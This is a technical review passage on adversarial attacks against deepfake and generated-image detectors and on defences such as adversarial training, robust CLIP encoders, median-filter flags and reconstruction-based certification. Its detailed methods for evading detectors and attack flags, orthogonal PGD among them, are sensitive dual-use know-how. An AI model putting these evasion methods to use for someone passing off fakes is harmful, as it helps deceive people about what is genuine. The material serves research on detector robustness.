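Among the 11 image entries, this one had the highest evasion rate against both the organisers' and the participants' detectors. It finished second overall because the winner's faces scored higher for quality. Two other teams came close against the participants' detectors, with evasion rates of 56.6% and 56.0%. Their rates against the organisers' detectors were 84.8% and 75.4%.

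All 11 entries did better against the organisers' detectors than against the participants'. The difference was about 33 points for Kim and colleagues' entry, and the median was 27. The participants' detectors were evidently harder to evade in general, so most of the drop may be unrelated to how well this perturbation transferred.

The participants' detectors also varied greatly in quality, which makes the 57.6% hard to interpret. One labelled almost every image real and caught only 5.7% of the participants' fakes. Another caught 84% of them but flagged more than 80% of the real photographs as fake. On average, the 22 detectors in ImageCLEF's results missed about 41% of the participants' fakes. Kim and colleagues' images therefore did considerably better than the average entry, but only a test of the same faces without the perturbation could show how much PGD contributed.

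The 2025 challenge didn't have this problem. Both released detectors had labelled every original image fake, and the hidden ViT was nearly perfect on them, so almost every successful evasion of these three detectors must have come from altering the image. The gap between evasion rates of a few per cent there and well over half at ImageCLEF doesn't mean that attacks became far more transferable in a year.

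### Why cropping to the face weakened the attack

Kim and colleagues computed their perturbations for the whole image, which was 256 pixels wide. They found that many stopped working when a detector first cropped the image to the face.

Suppose the detector crops a square 160 pixels wide around the face and enlarges it to 224 pixels. The crop contains only 39% of the picture's area, so more than 60% of the changed pixels no longer affect the logit. Enlarging the crop stretches the rest of the perturbation to 1.4 times its width, which misaligns its fine patterns, as Neekhara and colleagues described for mismatched face crops. The attack's random resizing offered little protection because it changed the scale only slightly.

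Kim and colleagues could not find perturbations within 2/255 that worked on both the whole picture and the face crop. They call evasion under face cropping "structurally infeasible", which is a broader claim than their experiments support. Hussain and colleagues had already fooled face-cropping detectors by computing the gradient through the crop, though they knew which crop to expect and allowed changes of up to 16/255. An attacker who doesn't know whether the detector crops has to make one small perturbation work for both inputs.

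Some detectors still labelled the cropped fakes real, while others regained much of their accuracy. The team later tried to use such differences between detectors to flag attacked images. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the participants' detectors cropped the face, so it is unknown how much cropping affected the official result.

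## Defences tested against PGD

In an adaptive test of a defence, testers compute new perturbations against the defended detector, as an attacker who knew about the defence would. Many studies instead reuse attacked images computed on the undefended detector. A defence can do very well on those images and still fail against PGD run on the defended detector.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

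min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and standard training handles the outer minimum. Each weight update changes the network, so PGD has to recompute the perturbations every time. With the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used, an update takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

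Serrano and colleagues trained their five face detectors with a version of adversarial training that takes less compute. They trained each detector from scratch on a mixture of 80% unattacked images and 20% images attacked with a perturbation budget of 9/255. They apparently computed the attacked training images once, on the original detectors, and did not update them during training. The attacked test images were also computed on the original detectors. The table shows the share of attacked images misclassified when they were computed on the undefended version of the same detector, averaged over the five detectors.

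| Attacks used in training | PGD | FGSM | FPBA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% | 20.2% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% | 31.5% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% | 28.6% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

Training on PGD images lowered the attacks' average success rate from 85.7% to 20.2%, and training on all three attacks lowered it to 1.1%. The paper's text compares the 20.2% with 99.6%, but 99.6% is the rate for PGD alone.

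The rates are close to zero only for attacks used in training. Detectors trained on PGD images misclassified almost no PGD images but 31.1% of FGSM images, although FGSM is a weaker attack with the same budget. If training had made the inner maximum small, every permitted perturbation would fail, including FGSM's. The detectors seem to have learned to recognise PGD's perturbations, which is much easier than learning to resist all perturbations of that size. When Serrano and colleagues trained on two attacks and tested on the third, the success rate was still between 29.7% and 35.7%.

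An attacker with full access to a PGD-trained detector could always reuse the old FGSM images, so the average white-box success rate is at least 31.1%. Running PGD on the retrained detector would probably succeed much more often, but the study didn't test this. The 1.1% for three-attack training may therefore be a poor guide to how often an attacker with the new weights would succeed.

Training on PGD images from several detectors improved the defence against transferred perturbations. When the attack images came from a different undefended detector, the average success rate was 68.7% without a defence and 34.2% after PGD training. It fell to 14.4% when the PGD training images came from all five detectors, and to 6.2% when training used all five detectors and all three attacks. The five detectors share a backbone, so this is again a test on similar models.

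Most of the benefit disappeared on Celeb-DF, the dataset absent from training. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 53.0% of images from the same detector and 55.8% from a different one. These rates rose to 58.4% and 59.9% after PGD training, to 59.1% and 60.8% after three-attack training, and to about 66% for both after training on FGSM images. Training on FPBA images gave the lowest rates, 47.5% and 48.9%.

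Serrano and colleagues also report a mitigation rate, the relative fall in the attack success rate. For PGD training on Celeb-DF, this rate is about 10%, even though the average success rate rose. They presumably averaged the ratios for individual attacks and detectors, so the success rates are the better guide.

The training barely reduced performance on unattacked images. AUROC on FaceForensics++ stayed between 0.943 and 0.955, compared with 0.954 before, and on Celeb-DF it rose from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829. A general loss of accuracy therefore can't easily explain the higher success rates on Celeb-DF, though the fixed threshold may have suited that dataset less well after retraining.

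### A more robust CLIP encoder

Mavali and colleagues moved the adversarial training to an earlier stage. They replaced the image encoder in UnivFD, the detector that adds one linear layer to CLIP, with RobustCLIP, a published version of the encoder that had already been through adversarial training. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, the objective is

min over φ of Eₓ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

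The new encoder should give an attacked image the features that the original encoder gives the clean one. This training needs no labels, real or fake. The linear layer then computes the logit z = w · φ(x) + b, so a perturbation can change the logit by at most

|Δz| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

If the features barely change, the logit barely changes too. The bound helps only if the features still separate real images from fake ones, because an encoder that gave every image the same features would be perfectly robust but unable to detect fakes.

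The defended versions, R2 and R4, use encoders trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Mavali and colleagues tested them against their strongest attack, the ensemble attack with diverse inputs, at 8/255. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three image collections.

| Detector | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, medium processing | Attacked, heavy processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.914 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 0.557 |
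| R2 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.788 | 0.738 |
| R4 | 0.844 | 0.757 | 0.783 | 0.746 |

R4 loses 7 points of AUROC on unattacked images and only another 9 under attack at twice the perturbation budget used in its training. R2 loses less on unattacked images but loses 19 points under attack. A service that expects few attacks might prefer R2, or no defence at all.

It is less clear how much of this improvement is real robustness. The attack's source models included DRCT-CLIP, which has the same encoder as the undefended UnivFD. If the source models were still undefended, replacing UnivFD's encoder also made it less similar to DRCT-CLIP, and that alone would probably weaken the attack. Running white-box PGD on R2 and R4 would separate this effect from real robustness.

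### Flagging attacked images with a median filter

A defender can also leave the detector unchanged and add a check that flags attacked images. Kim and colleagues tried this after the ImageCLEF competition, where their own perturbations had evaded most detectors. Their check uses a median filter, which replaces each colour value with the median of the 3-by-3 square centred on it. If the middle value is 108 and the other eight are all 100, the filter changes the 108 to 100.

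A PGD perturbation depends on fine detail in the pixel values, so the filter should undo much of its effect and let the logit return towards its original value. An ordinary picture should change less. The score is the size of the shift,

s(x) = | z(M(x)) − z(x) |

where M(x) is the filtered image. A high score suggests an attack. It doesn't reveal whether the picture is real or fake, and it needs no training beyond the choice of a threshold.

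In a first trial on 100 images per category, the filter shifted one detector's logit by an average of 31 on attacked images and 0.85 on real ones. Kim and colleagues initially missed this difference because their software converted logits to probabilities and back, and rounding near 0 and 1 reduced the shift of 31 to 0.30.

They then compared six detectors built on the same CLIP encoder. The best, EFFORT, keeps the main components of CLIP's weight matrices fixed and trains the remainder. The second best keeps the whole encoder fixed and trains one linear layer. The next table gives the score's AUROC for separating attacked from unattacked images.

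| Attacked images | EFFORT, uncompressed | EFFORT, JPEG 80 | Linear layer, uncompressed | Linear layer, JPEG 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition entry | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Other generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Reenactments | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The other four detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.78 on uncompressed images. The perturbation budget was 2/255 for the competition entry and 2/255 to 8/255 for the other sets. Kim and colleagues attacked EFFORT and 11 other detectors for their entry, but computed the other perturbations on different detectors. This may be why EFFORT's result on the entry is so much better, and 0.81 to 0.89 is a more realistic range for someone else's attack.

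If the scores of attacked and unattacked images follow bell curves of equal width, a check with an AUROC of 0.89 would catch only about 54% of attacked images at a threshold that flags 5% of unattacked ones. It would catch about 34% at an AUROC of 0.81 and about 90% at 0.98. If one image in 100 had been attacked, the 54% rate would mean about nine false alarms for every attacked image caught. The check doesn't change the detector's labels, so these false alarms are its only drawback on unattacked images.

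JPEG compression quickly weakens the signal. EFFORT's AUROC on face swaps fell from 0.85 at quality 95 to 0.69 at quality 80 and 0.47 at quality 70, which is no better than guessing. Combining four filters raised the result on the competition entry at quality 80 from 0.79 to 0.88, but no combination worked at quality 70 or below. Strong compression has already removed much of the fine detail that a median filter removes.

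### Compression that looks like an attack

Kim and colleagues turned to the median filter after two other signals had failed. The first was the uneven effect of cropping on different detectors. They cropped each picture in three ways, ran eight detectors on the results and recorded the 24 changes in fake probability. A classifier trained on these changes separated attacked from unattacked images with an AUROC of 0.981.

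But recompressing genuine photographs as JPEGs produced changes that followed almost the same pattern as those for attacked images, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 (1 means the same direction). On the competition's test images, the classifier wrongly flagged 87.2% of those with an estimated JPEG quality below 50, and 6.7% of those at 90 or above. On social media, it would mostly have flagged images that were merely compressed.

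Their next signal was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an image's internal features f are:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average of the features for ordinary images and Σ describes how they vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where ordinary images vary little. With features from a single layer, this score failed in the same way. For telling attacked images from photographs compressed at quality 80, its AUROC was 0.18 for one detector and 0.07 for another, so the compressed photographs usually scored as more unusual than the attacked images.

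Combining the distances from five layers gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on a pilot set of 400 images. When Kim and colleagues refitted the averages on the competition's 24,404 test images, the method caught none of their own 1,002 attacked images. The test images were more varied and the average distance was almost seven times as large, so the cut-off learned in the pilot no longer applied. A method for flagging attacked images therefore needs testing on images with an ordinary mixture of sources and compression, even before anyone tries to evade it.

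### Attackers who know about the flag

To get past a flagged detector, an attacker has to fool the classifier and keep the flag's score low with a single perturbation. The obvious approach is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses,

L_classifier + λ · g

where g is the flag's score. But a suitable λ is hard to find, and the best value may change during the attack. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe the usual failure as perturbation waste. The attack keeps lowering a flag score that is already low enough, and has no budget left to change the label.

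Their simpler remedy, selective descent, works on one goal at a time. While the label is still correct, each step tries to change it. Once the label is wrong, each step lowers the flag's score instead. The two goals can still conflict, so that every step towards one undoes progress on the other. Orthogonal PGD removes the conflicting part of the step. If a is the direction that best changes the label and b the direction that best lowers the flag's score, the attack moves along

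u = a − (a · b / b · b) b

In a picture with two colour values, a might be (2, 1) and b might be (−1, 1). Their product a · b is −1, so a step along a would raise the flag's score. The corrected direction is (1.5, 1.5). Its product with b is zero, so a small step leaves the flag's score unchanged. Its product with a is 4.5, so the step still helps to change the label. When the label is already wrong, the attack swaps the roles of a and b.

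Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published defences designed to flag attacks on ordinary image classifiers. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier gave the image the wrong label they had chosen and the defence, set to flag 5% of unattacked images, did not flag it. The table uses a perturbation budget of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.6/255.

| Defence | What the flag examines | Success in the original tests | Success of the better new attack |
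|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Internal activity that matches planted weaknesses | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Activity in the network's dense layers | At most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second classifier that transforms the image | At most 9% | 93% |
| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

At 8/255 the new attacks always succeeded, and they still succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time when the flag was strict enough to stop half of all unattacked images. Neither selective descent nor orthogonal PGD was always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, selective descent succeeded 83% of the time and orthogonal PGD only 37%, so testing with orthogonal PGD alone would have overrated the defence.

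None of these defences was protecting a deepfake detector, but the same method is easy to apply to one. The median-filter score is the difference between two logits, and backpropagation works through a median filter by sending the gradient to the pixel that supplied the median. An attacker could lower the logit until the label changed, then reduce the gap between the filtered and unfiltered logits. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed around EFFORT could plausibly evade both the classifier and the flag, but they didn't try one. Fooling both might take a perturbation larger than 2/255, in which case the flag would still be somewhat useful.

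In *XAI-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, Pinhasov, Lapid and colleagues (2024) ran adaptive attacks on their deepfake defence. When a detector labels a face real, their system computes a map of how strongly each pixel affected the decision, for example from the size of the gradient. A ResNet-50 then takes the face and the map as input and classifies the image as attacked or not. They trained it for Xception and EfficientNet-B4 detectors, using PGD images with a budget of 16/255.

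Against PGD that did not account for the flag, accuracy reached 99.6% for EfficientNet and 95.9% for Xception with the best type of map. EfficientNet's accuracy was still 85% to 89% when the researchers replaced the maps with blank images, so much of the evidence was in the face itself. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was harder to detect, and EfficientNet's accuracy against it was at most 63% with any type of map.

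PGD that minimised the sum of the detector's loss and the flag's loss, an approach Bryniarski and colleagues criticise, reduced accuracy to 0% for Xception and 0.16% for EfficientNet. With the same budget, PGD using a different adaptive loss, which favoured a real label and a map close to the original, reduced accuracy to 0.24% for Xception but left it at 98.6% for EfficientNet. Someone who had tried only the second loss would have wrongly concluded that the EfficientNet version resists attackers who know about the flag.

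Pinhasov and colleagues consider adaptive attacks unrealistic because someone uploading a video to a platform wouldn't have access to the flag. That fairly describes many attackers, but it means the defence depends on keeping the flag secret. An attacker could train a similar flag and hope that the perturbation transfers, but the study didn't test this.

### Certifying some photographs and declining to judge the rest

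*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that certifies a picture as authentic if none of a set of known generators can reproduce it closely, and otherwise abstains. The method never labels a picture fake, so an attacker can make it abstain on a genuine photograph but can't make it call the photograph fake.

The method runs a generator backwards from the picture to random noise, then forwards again, and compares the result x̃ with the original x. It is related to AEROBLADE but uses the whole generator instead of just the autoencoder. The comparison combines four measures of similarity,

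s = −0.0181 · PSNR + 1.380 · SSIM − 4.058 · (1 − LPIPS) + 8.066 · CLIP

where CLIP is the cosine similarity of the two pictures' CLIP features. The authenticity score is A = 1 / (1 + e^(0.9s)), so a close reconstruction usually gives a low score. The threshold for each generator is the value that only 1% of generated images exceed. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium it is 0.0365.

"Certify" has a weaker meaning here than in research on certified robustness, where it means proving mathematically that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. Hashmi and colleagues measure an error rate on sample images, which holds only for the kinds of image and attack they sampled. To allow for attacks, they ran PGD on the generated images at 8/255, through an approximation of the reconstruction process, and set a stricter threshold of 0.038.

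They also ran PGD at 8/255 on 20 existing detectors, with full access to each, using 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. Accuracy ranged from 37% to 93% before the attack. Afterwards, no detector classified more than 1.75% of images correctly, and 12 misclassified every image, including OmniAID, which had been the most accurate at 93.25%.

The new method was tested against an attacker who generated 100 images from one prompt, chose the one with the highest authenticity score and perturbed it with PGD. The chosen image scored 0.0148 before PGD and 0.0154 after, far below both thresholds. Unlike most of the tests above, this one is adaptive, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

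One problem is that the test used a single prompt. Putting the average measurements for generated images into the formula gives a score of about 0.0155, so even the best of the 100 was slightly below a typical generated image. Some generated images are much harder to reconstruct, and by design 1% of them pass the ordinary threshold without any perturbation. An attacker who made 100 unrelated images, each with a 1% chance of passing, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one certified.

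The PGD attack may also have been weak. Generated images scored 0.0178 after JPEG compression at quality 30 and 0.0272 at quality 10, both higher than PGD reached, although compression isn't designed to raise the score. These may not be the same images, but the comparison suggests that the approximate gradients guided the attack poorly. If the other measures stayed the same, lowering the CLIP similarity by 0.13 would be enough to raise a score of 0.0148 past the stricter threshold. PGD can easily disturb CLIP's features, so a direct attack on that term seems worth testing. The attacks of Demchenko and colleagues on AEROBLADE might not work here unchanged, because they increase LPIPS, which lowers this score.

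Hashmi and colleagues also tried 24 ordinary image changes, such as cropping, added text and noise, and none raised the score above 0.038. But they report only one score for each change, presumably an average over images. The score for strong noise was 0.0366. If that is an average, far more than 1% of the noisy images probably exceeded 0.038. Noise that strong is easy to see, so a person might reject those images.

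The drawback of abstention is that the method certifies few genuine photographs. A photograph with average measurements would score about 0.022, which is below the threshold, so the method would abstain. Hashmi and colleagues criticise other detectors for certifying almost no photographs when at most 1% of fakes may pass, but they don't report the corresponding share for their own method. Its AUROC is 0.885, so under the bell-curve assumption it would certify roughly a quarter of photographs at that limit. Each check also takes about 12 seconds per generator on a workstation graphics card.

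Of 3,000 pictures from Reddit, 37.2% were above the threshold for Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, but only 1.8% to 2.6% were above the thresholds for four newer generator configurations. Hashmi and colleagues present this as evidence that fewer pictures can be verified as generators improve. But they reconstructed every picture with Stable Diffusion 3 and changed only the threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how many pictures the older generator could reproduce. The collection also included AI art, and nobody had checked which pictures were genuine.
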